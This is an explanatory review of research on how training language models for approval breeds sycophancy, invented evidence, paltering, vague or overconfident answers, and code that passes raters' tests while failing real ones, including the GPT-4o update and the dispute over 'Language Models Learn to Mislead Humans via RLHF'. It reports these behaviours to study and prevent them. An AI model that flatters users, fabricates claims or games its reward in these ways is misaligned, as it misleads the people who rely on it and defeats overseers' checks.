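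Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably. A strongly optimized model could exploit mistakes in either judgment. In the therapy experiment, for example, a model could avoid explicit agreement and still encourage the user.

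### When the model can't tell users apart

A developer might try to prevent targeting by hiding information about users from the model. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users who want validation and those who don't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from 0% to 50%.

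The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. Two AI judges recorded whether each reply told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. The original model did this for 34% of the posters at fault. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised the figure by 3 to 4 points. Training without such users didn't change it.

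The model had become more lenient with everyone, including people who asked for honesty. In runs where about a quarter or half of the users wanted validation, the model's endorsement of posters at fault rose by an average of 13 points when the posters made no request and 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong. The difference could be due to chance.

The model could still distinguish the two groups of posters about as well as before. If it does, and endorsement of posters at fault rises from 34% to 47%, endorsement of the others should rise from 61% to about 73%. The model's agreement with the forum would stay at about 63%, because fewer mistakes about the others would offset more mistakes about posters at fault. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the increase in false reassurance.

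When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly targeted users according to their goals. It endorsed at least 96% of the posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Hiding the users' goals therefore spread the errors over everyone rather than removing them. One run that gave each type of user a meaningless label didn't produce targeting, unlike the experiment with favourite colours. But training in that run also went differently in other ways, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

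The users were simulated, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and the forum's verdicts are only a stand-in for the truth. But comparing different shares of validation-seeking users provides strong evidence that the mix of users caused the change in this setting.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

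The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several rewards, and the main one had been limiting sycophancy. The company's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward's influence.

Even a small weight on user ratings can make an agreeable answer score higher than a candid one on some questions. Suppose the main reward, with a weight of 1, puts the candid answer ahead by 3 points on one question and by 1 point on another, while user ratings put the agreeable answer ahead by 5 points on both. The agreeable answer scores higher overall on the first question only if user ratings have a weight above 0.6, but on the second it does so at any weight above 0.2. A developer who tested mostly questions like the first could raise the weight to 0.5 without seeing a problem.

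OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. That response was a poor check because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win users' approval.

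The episode is the best-known example of this failure in a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the user ratings. Meta's test is better evidence of what a user reward does on its own, because its three versions differed only in the weight on Love reactions.

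### Why annotators and users differ

Paid annotators and users can give opposite ratings to the same answer, and optimizing for each group's approval gives a model different weaknesses to exploit. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A user's messages, saved memories and profile reveal much more about that user. An annotator who also holds the conversation being rated is an exception, since their messages can reveal something about them too.

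Models already respond to this information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without first training them on those users' ratings, and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across the models.

Users also judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception is likely to believe it, while an independent annotator may not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts will therefore be more sycophantic, but they haven't tested this.

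Annotators rate the answers a developer assigns them, while users choose whether to react. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a Love reaction. If 2% of users are susceptible to flattery and react five times as often as everyone else, they supply about 9% of the reactions. To correct for this, a developer has to know who reacts and why.

These differences don't always favour annotators. Annotators are often short of time, as Wen and colleagues' were, and they rarely see what happens afterwards, whereas a programmer who uses the code learns whether it works. Williams and colleagues regard Wen and colleagues' results as a conservative guide to what would happen with users. But reading and programming tasks are too different from conversations about harmful urges to support a numerical comparison.

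Later experience doesn't correct every kind of mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and were more common in personal subjects such as relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

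Ratings fell below average when users had visibly acted on distorted choices, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. The data don't show that the distortion caused the high ratings, since people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. They do suggest that waiting for users to experience the consequences would correct bad advice more reliably than it would correct false beliefs, since people may never learn that those beliefs are wrong.

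## Answer forms that win approval without being correct

A rater can mark down a false statement only after noticing that it is false. A sum or a familiar date is easy to check, while a quotation from an obscure archive might take hours. The advantage of true answers over false ones therefore depends partly on how an answer is written, which the model controls. Even if the question and the rater stay the same, a model can gain approval by making its false statements harder to check.

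Suppose each statement a rater accepts adds 1 point to an answer's approval, and each false statement the rater catches subtracts 4. An invented statement then gains points on average if the rater catches it less than 20% of the time. If raters catch 55% of inventions about famous events and 5% of inventions about obscure documents, the first kind loses 1.75 points on average and the second gains 0.75. Strong optimization would therefore teach the model to stop inventing claims about famous events and invent more about obscure documents. If the model initially makes both kinds equally often, the average invention loses 0.5 points, so a developer who looks only at that average might wrongly conclude that approval rewards honesty.

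### Many specific claims

A rater with a few minutes can check only a few claims, however many an answer contains. Suppose the rater checks three at random. If an answer has five claims and one is false, the rater finds the false one 60% of the time. If it has 25 claims and five are false, the rater finds at least one false claim only about 50% of the time, although there are five times as many errors.

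In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on what makes AI systems persuasive in conversation. The experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with each position from 0 to 100. An AI system with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Many of the issues had no correct answer, so accuracy here refers to the individual claims.

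Hackenburg and colleagues tested best-of-N, among other methods, with belief change as the measure of approval. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's beliefs. At each turn, the model being tested wrote at least 12 replies, and this reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. On two open models from Meta, the method raised persuasion by 2.32 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, possibly because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

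The table shows how this and three other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26, within chance | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to invent information, largest open model | −0.73, within chance | −2.51 |

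The most persuasive of eight prompts told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a prompt that simply asked them to be persuasive. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts, but the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Giving a model information about the participant, which it could use to target its arguments, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average.

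The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Conversations would contain 22.1 claims instead of the average 5.6, and 29.7% would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. Accurate claims would roughly triple, from 4.7 to 15.5 per conversation, while inaccurate ones would rise about sevenfold, from 0.9 to 6.6.

Falsehood seems to have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told the largest open model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they also found no evidence across all conditions that inaccurate claims added to persuasion. Costello and colleagues' comparison of frontier models fits this. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories more than Gemini 3 Pro did, although only 41% of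 its claims for them were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation either. Across the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 claims the reward model added per conversation would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added to persuasion. The reward model was probably also selecting for something the researchers didn't count.

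### Invented evidence

Choosing among a dozen replies is fairly light optimization. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead, with cases from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, acted as the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as a juror who began either neutral (50% probability of convicting) or stubborn (10%).

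The prosecutor sent three messages, and its reward was the rise in the juror's probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The reward didn't depend on whether its claims matched the evidence. Over 100 training steps, the average rise with the stubborn juror went from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one, out of a possible 90.

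Fabricated claims also increased, from about one per case to more than six. After training with the stubborn juror, the prosecutor invented evidence in nearly every case, compared with 73% of cases after training with the neutral one. It also pressured the juror more, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The trained models invented more even when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they had never trained on.

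Wei and colleagues looked for 42 strategies in 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressuring the juror were among the strategies most strongly correlated with a higher final probability of conviction. Several honest strategies, including logical argument, also had positive correlations, but the prosecutor's reward did not favor them over dishonest ones.

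The juror was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would believe the inventions. The same Qwen model also audited the conversations. When its task was to compare claims with the evidence, it identified fabrications that had not kept it from finding the case convincing as a juror. A rater who could find an error might likewise miss it when asked only which answer is better.

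Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the prosecutor models whether each one was true. The models became worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes when asked mid-trial.

In another experiment, models seemed to keep their knowledge but stop reporting it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants that could see product information, while the customer could see only the price. It compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3-8B, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

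| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The assistant had no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so about 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training were ones it knew to be true, compared with only about 39% after training. Training changed what the assistant told customers much more than what it appeared to believe, which Liang and colleagues estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers.

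### Misleading with true statements

Requiring every claim to be accurate makes it harder for a model to invent facts, but doesn't stop it from misleading people. In their third experiment, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted conspiracy theories, only 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the instruction. Average belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for them and fell by 11.0 when it argued against them. The instruction therefore gave the truth a clear advantage without making the arguments against the theories significantly less persuasive.

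Part of this edge arose because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it while laying out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which implies that it rose by about 8 points in the rest. Non-compliance therefore accounts for a little under half of the drop from the 11.9-point increase in the second experiment. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would argue for either side, the true side led by 3.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.1.

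Much of the remaining effect seems to have come from the model paltering, which means choosing true statements that give a false impression. In one example from Liang and colleagues, an assistant mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. They also found that RLHF made paltering more common and more harmful.

About 0.7 false claims per conversation remained, and they may explain some of the effect. But false claims don't seem to have been necessary. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief by 5.1 points with the instruction and by 11.5 points without it, which is almost the same as the average for all conversations without the instruction. This comparison wasn't randomized, and it may partly reflect which theories people chose.

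A calculation shows how strong selective evidence can be. Suppose there are 20 independent facts about a theory, five that support it and 15 that count against it, and each is 1.5 times as likely if the side it favours is right. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the theory and hears all 20 should end at about 2%. If an answer gives them only the five supporting facts and they treat those as a fair sample, they will end at about 88%. Checking each fact wouldn't help, because all five are true, so they would have to ask what the answer left out.

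In this example, the true side has more facts, but that helps only if the answer has room for them. With five facts each, the two sides are equally persuasive: the false side raises the person's confidence in the false claim to 88%, and the true side lowers it to 12%. With all 15 of its facts, the true side could lower it to about 0.2%. Longer answers can therefore favour the truth when every claim has to be accurate, but they may favour falsehood when a model can invent claims, because the rater has more to check.

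### Vague answers and confident ones

A vague statement is hard to prove wrong because few facts could contradict it. Under the earlier scoring, suppose a model's specific claims are right 70% of the time, while a vague statement always earns 0.5 points. If raters catch only 5% of the errors, a specific claim earns 0.93 points on average, and the model scores higher by being specific even when it is guessing. If raters catch half the errors, a specific claim averages 0.25 points, and if they catch all of them, −0.5, so the model scores higher by being vague. Stricter checking can therefore lead a model to replace wrong answers with vague ones unless raters also give more credit for correct details.

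*Machine Bullshit* defines weasel words as qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say", and empty rhetoric as fluent text with no substance. Liang and colleagues asked people to identify these forms, along with paltering and unverified claims. The participants barely agreed, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters disagree this much about whether an answer is evasive, they are unlikely to penalize evasion consistently.

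Raters don't necessarily like vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as vagueness or technical jargon, and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. For vagueness and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, usually because they preferred the vaguer or more technical answer. However, the vagueness test used mostly scientific questions, for which a vague answer is an obvious fault.

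Reward models also give higher scores to answers that sound certain. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When only the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with a warning. Optimizing against such a model would teach an AI system to leave out the warnings that help people know when to check its answers.

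### A conversational manner

An answer's tone can make it more believable without adding anything a reader could check. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question and gave them false information in reply. One version of the assistant was more conversational than the other, and people who used it found the information more credible. The researchers attribute this to those people having a weaker sense that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgment.

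McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Because all the answers were false, the experiment shows that a conversational manner can help false answers, but not whether it helps them more than true ones.

The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. The icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the drop in their trust doesn't reliably measure the effect of checking.

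A conversation can also persuade people because it gives them more information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, replacing the conversation with a single message made little difference. The conversations in the first study lasted nine minutes on average, so some of their advantage may come from how much more the AI could tell people rather than from its manner.

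### Length and layout

Layout can matter more to raters than a small truth advantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from data that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score lead of 0.64, about three times the lead of an answer that wins 55% of the time. If correctness gave an answer that smaller lead, and layout and correctness added to the score independently, a wrong answer with a list would beat a correct one without a list about 61% of the time.

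That calculation probably overstates the effect of layout, because the structured answers may have been better in other ways. A list can also make an answer easier to read, which is a good reason to prefer it. But reward models can exaggerate the preference for structure. On the rewritten pairs, they chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

Reward models' preference for long answers has been a known problem for years, and some developers have now overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong solution to a primary-school maths problem and a correct one that was either about as long or more than twice as long. An older reward model was no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually picked the correct solution when it was longer. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong solution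 when the correct one was longer.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases by editing the reward models' internal activity. For length, they took the difference between the average activity for long answers and for short ones, then removed that component when the model scored new answers. The method worked reasonably well for length and for expressions of uncertainty. It didn't work for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

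Successfully correcting a bias may still do little for accuracy. Fein and colleagues corrected for length bias when using best-of-64 on maths problems. This nearly eliminated the link between length and score among answers to the same question, but raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Penalties for a single form

When a developer penalizes one form, the model may win approval with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in an answer. As they increased the penalty from zero, the average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

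Models trained without the length penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty made the model less likely to express doubt, which takes extra words and tends to get lower scores from reward models anyway. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

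A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Among 14,375 answers to people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Telling someone they are right takes less explanation. However, the penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy in the training experiment.

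A developer who tests the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of existing answers could miss this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an effective correction and a harmful one can get identical results on such a test, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. The difference appears only in the answers a model gives after training on the corrected reward. They recommend measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of those answers. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it.

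Wei and colleagues first told the prosecutor model which strategies were acceptable, and in some runs also trained it on 614 honest examples. These steps reduced misconduct at the start, by as much as 45% in one case, but the improvement faded once they trained the model on belief change alone. Its written reasoning sometimes noted that a strategy was forbidden just before the model used it. They then penalized 11 dishonest or coercive strategies together.

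Training the prosecutor to recognize fabrications didn't help much either. It became almost perfect at identifying them, but the reward for making false claims stayed the same, and it used about as many dishonest and coercive strategies as before.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked better, reducing the number of these strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. When the models had first trained on honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72% and 60%. The models still became more persuasive, but by less than without the penalty. Most of the improvement came from less coercion, while invention and misrepresentation were harder to remove. One possible reason is that the penalty depended only on whether a strategy appeared at all, so after one invented claim, further inventions didn't lower the reward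 any more.

The same Qwen model supplied the penalties and measured the results, so more misconduct may remain than it detected. A prosecutor trained to avoid the penalties could have learned to invent evidence in ways that Qwen misses.

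## Whether becoming correct is the cheapest route to approval

Tricks of presentation would matter less if training eventually made a model correct as well, and there is a good argument that it should. If raters score true answers higher, other things equal, a model can always gain approval by replacing a false answer with an equally well-presented true one. Good presentation can't replace this gain, because it helps true and false answers alike. It also has limits, since an answer can be only so clear or confident. And a false answer may need a different defence for each thing a rater might check, while a true one should pass every check.

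The argument shows that becoming correct earns some approval, but not that it earns more than other changes would for the same amount of training.

### Approval gained per unit of effort

Suppose that learning to answer some kind of question correctly takes 5 units of training effort and adds 10 points of approval, while learning to present answers better takes 1 unit and adds 6 points. Effort means whatever limits the training run, such as computing time, rated examples or how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point. Correctness adds more approval in total, but only 2 points per unit of effort, compared with 6 for presentation. Training usually produces the fastest gains first, so the model's presentation improves before its accuracy does.

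What happens next depends on how quickly the gains from presentation shrink. In the table, each further unit the model puts into presentation adds a fixed percentage of what the previous unit added. Each of the first 5 units it puts into correctness adds 2 points.

| Gain from each unit of presentation, relative to the last | Units spent on presentation first | Approval gained by then | Units until the model is correct |
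|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 11 | 41 | 16 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | Never |

The optimistic argument holds in the first three rows if training lasts long enough. It fails in the last row, where the model always has another way to improve its presentation.

A limit on training can stop a model just before it would learn to be correct. If a KL penalty subtracts 2.5 points for each unit of effort, the model in the first row learns two units of presentation and then stops, because the penalty for becoming correct would exceed the approval gained. With a penalty of 1.8 points, the model would go on to become correct. Stopping early does harm here because the truth always adds to approval, whereas in earlier examples it helped because the highest-scoring answers were false.

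Becoming correct sometimes takes little effort, because the model already has the answer from its initial training on text and only needs to learn to state it. If that takes 1 unit of effort instead of 5, correctness earns 10 points per unit and comes first. With these gains, it comes first whenever it takes less than about 1.7 units.

It can also be hard to start improving correctness. Suppose an answer is correct only if all three of its steps are right. A model that gets each step right half the time gives a correct answer 12.5% of the time. Improving one step from 50% to 60% raises this to 15%, which adds only 0.25 points on average if a correct answer earns 10. If the model already gets each step right 90% of the time, perfecting one of them raises accuracy from 72.9% to 81%, which adds 0.81 points. Early improvements in correctness therefore add the least, whereas early improvements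 in presentation add the most. A person might accept small gains at first to get larger ones later, but training only reinforces what already scores better.

### When an evaluator can induce honest effort

Teachers and employers face a similar problem when they can see a person's results but not how the person achieved them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives an exact condition under which a scoring rule can make honest effort worthwhile.

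In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only certain features of the result, such as a test mark. Feature i has the value

F_i = f_i(α_1i × x_1 + α_2i × x_2 + …)

where x_j is the effort spent on action j and α_ji is how much a unit of that effort contributes to the feature. The function f_i always rises with effort, at a constant or diminishing rate. The evaluator combines the features into a score, using any rule that never penalizes an agent for higher features and always rewards an increase in at least one of them. The agent then chooses the actions that give the highest score.

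Kleinberg and Raghavan test whether the evaluator can induce a particular action by computing κ, the smallest amount of effort, spread over any of the available actions, that would make every feature at least as high as one unit of effort on that action would. κ can't be more than 1, because the agent could simply keep the original unit. If κ is less than 1, the agent can drop the action, match all its results and have effort left over, so no scoring rule will induce it. If κ equals 1, the evaluator can choose feature weights that make it best to spend the whole budget on that action. The budget and the functions f_i affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

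Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose a unit of effort adds 2 to both marks if spent studying, 3 to the test mark alone if spent cheating, and 3 to the homework mark alone if spent copying. Dishonesty raises either mark faster, but matching one unit of studying on both marks takes two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or one and a third units in total. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice. With constant returns and equal weights, studying adds 2 points per unit to the grade and cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If studying added only 1 to each mark, the student could match it with two-thirds of a unit of dishonest effort, and no grading scheme would make studying the best choice.

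Raters can help make correctness the easier route to approval by checking several things that only a correct answer improves together. For example, working out the right answer might help an AI pass checks on both its calculation and its supporting source, while inventing a source helps with only the source check. If raters checked only sources, inventing one could be easier than working out the answer.

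In the earlier example, approval was the only feature, and a unit of effort added 2 points through correctness or 6 through presentation. If that ratio never changed, κ would be one-third and no scoring rule could induce correctness. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a fixed ratio, because their model adds up the contributions of different actions before applying diminishing returns. An action that adds more per unit of effort then keeps that advantage however much the agent does of it. In the first three rows of the table, by contrast, presentation has its own diminishing returns, so the agent eventually puts effort into correctness.

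Hiding the scoring rule is not a reliable solution because people can infer it from the decisions, as Kleinberg and Raghavan note. In reinforcement learning, every reward gives the model some information about the rule.

A model in training also differs from their agent, who knows every available action and chooses the best one. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model has tried, so it may miss an easy deception or an honest method that would have worked better. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of the original assumptions by allowing more general costs of effort and agents who don't fully understand the scoring rule.

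### Rewarding only what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, some of which an employer can't measure. For example, a school can pay teachers for their pupils' test scores but may have no good measure of curiosity. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

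B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which extra work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further work on that same task. If both tasks simply use up the same time, C₁₂ equals C₂₂ and the expression becomes B₁ − B₂. Any bonus then does harm if extra effort is worth more on the unmeasured task than on the measured one. The formula applies only if the worker would do some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it.

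A language model meets a version of this last condition, because its earlier training already makes it correct on many questions. If raters can't judge correctness, and improving presentation makes the model less accurate, light training for approval may be better than heavy training. But presentation and accuracy can also improve together. For example, writing out a calculation might please raters and help the model avoid mistakes. In that case, C₁₂ is negative and the formula supports a larger reward for presentation.

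### Approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF gains approval by making answers more correct or by other means. They used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for questions about long stories and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each model to imitate example answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

The reading task had two versions. In one, the reward model was trained on data from Khan and colleagues' debate study, in which people judged arguments about the same kind of story. In the other, it was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming task used the two-test reward described in the first section.

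Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site then judged the reading answers, and ten students judged the programs. They earned more for judging correctly. Approval rose while correctness barely changed, and the raters became worse at judging the answers.

| Set-up | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
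| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these figures only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't have come from the trained model making its mistakes on questions that were harder to judge.

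The raters tried just as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, at 558 seconds compared with 540. Error rates rose for most raters, between 71% and 90% of them depending on the set-up.

The starting model also invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model could begin an argument defending one answer and end it defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's passed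 58.3%, but the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy then improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often. The training method could therefore improve accuracy when the reward measured it.

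### The dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the reading experiment gave the model almost no chance to succeed honestly. They examined the published code and found that the model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, although the stories averaged about 5,000. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could score how plausible the argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story.

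GPT-4o judged that the shortened story lacked enough information to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. Its judgment could be wrong, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

Given these figures, a model that answered perfectly whenever it had enough information and guessed between the two options otherwise would be right only about 56% or 57% of the time. The starting model was already right about 52% of the time, so training could raise its accuracy by only about 4 or 5 percentage points. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each model learned to give the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

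They then gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B to handle the longer text. They also told the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% after the original training.

In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but removed the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, but it didn't fall in this run. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the original decline, and the older model or its instructions must have contributed.

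Chandna and colleagues describe the disappearance of this pattern as the end of reward hacking. But their definition requires accuracy to fall, and Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy hardly changed. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance while it became more persuasive would still fit Wen and colleagues' result.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's flaws were deliberate. People with limited time can't check a long text for every answer, and they withheld the story to imitate this. They said they hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. They accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

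The reward model had less information than the human raters it was meant to represent. Real raters often can't check everything, but those in the experiment had the story for three minutes. Khan and colleagues' judges also couldn't read the story, but they could see which quotations were genuine. A model therefore couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real, as it could with the reward model.

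The re-run covers only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. The 24.1-point increase came from the task-specific reward model, which Chandna and colleagues didn't re-run, although they expect the same problems there. They showed that accuracy can improve, but they had no human raters, so they didn't measure whether the new model's remaining mistakes were more convincing. Their results also give no reason to doubt the finding that the original models misled people. The dispute is about why the models learned to mislead and how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

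The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that a model can learn to satisfy raters' checks without solving the problem, at least when the reward covers only the simplest tests.

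### Correctness has to be reachable and visible

The effort model helps to explain both sets of results. Let g be the approval that an answer earns when the grader can tell that it is correct, v the share of questions on which the grader can tell, and c the effort needed to become correct. The approval gained per unit of effort is then

v × g / c

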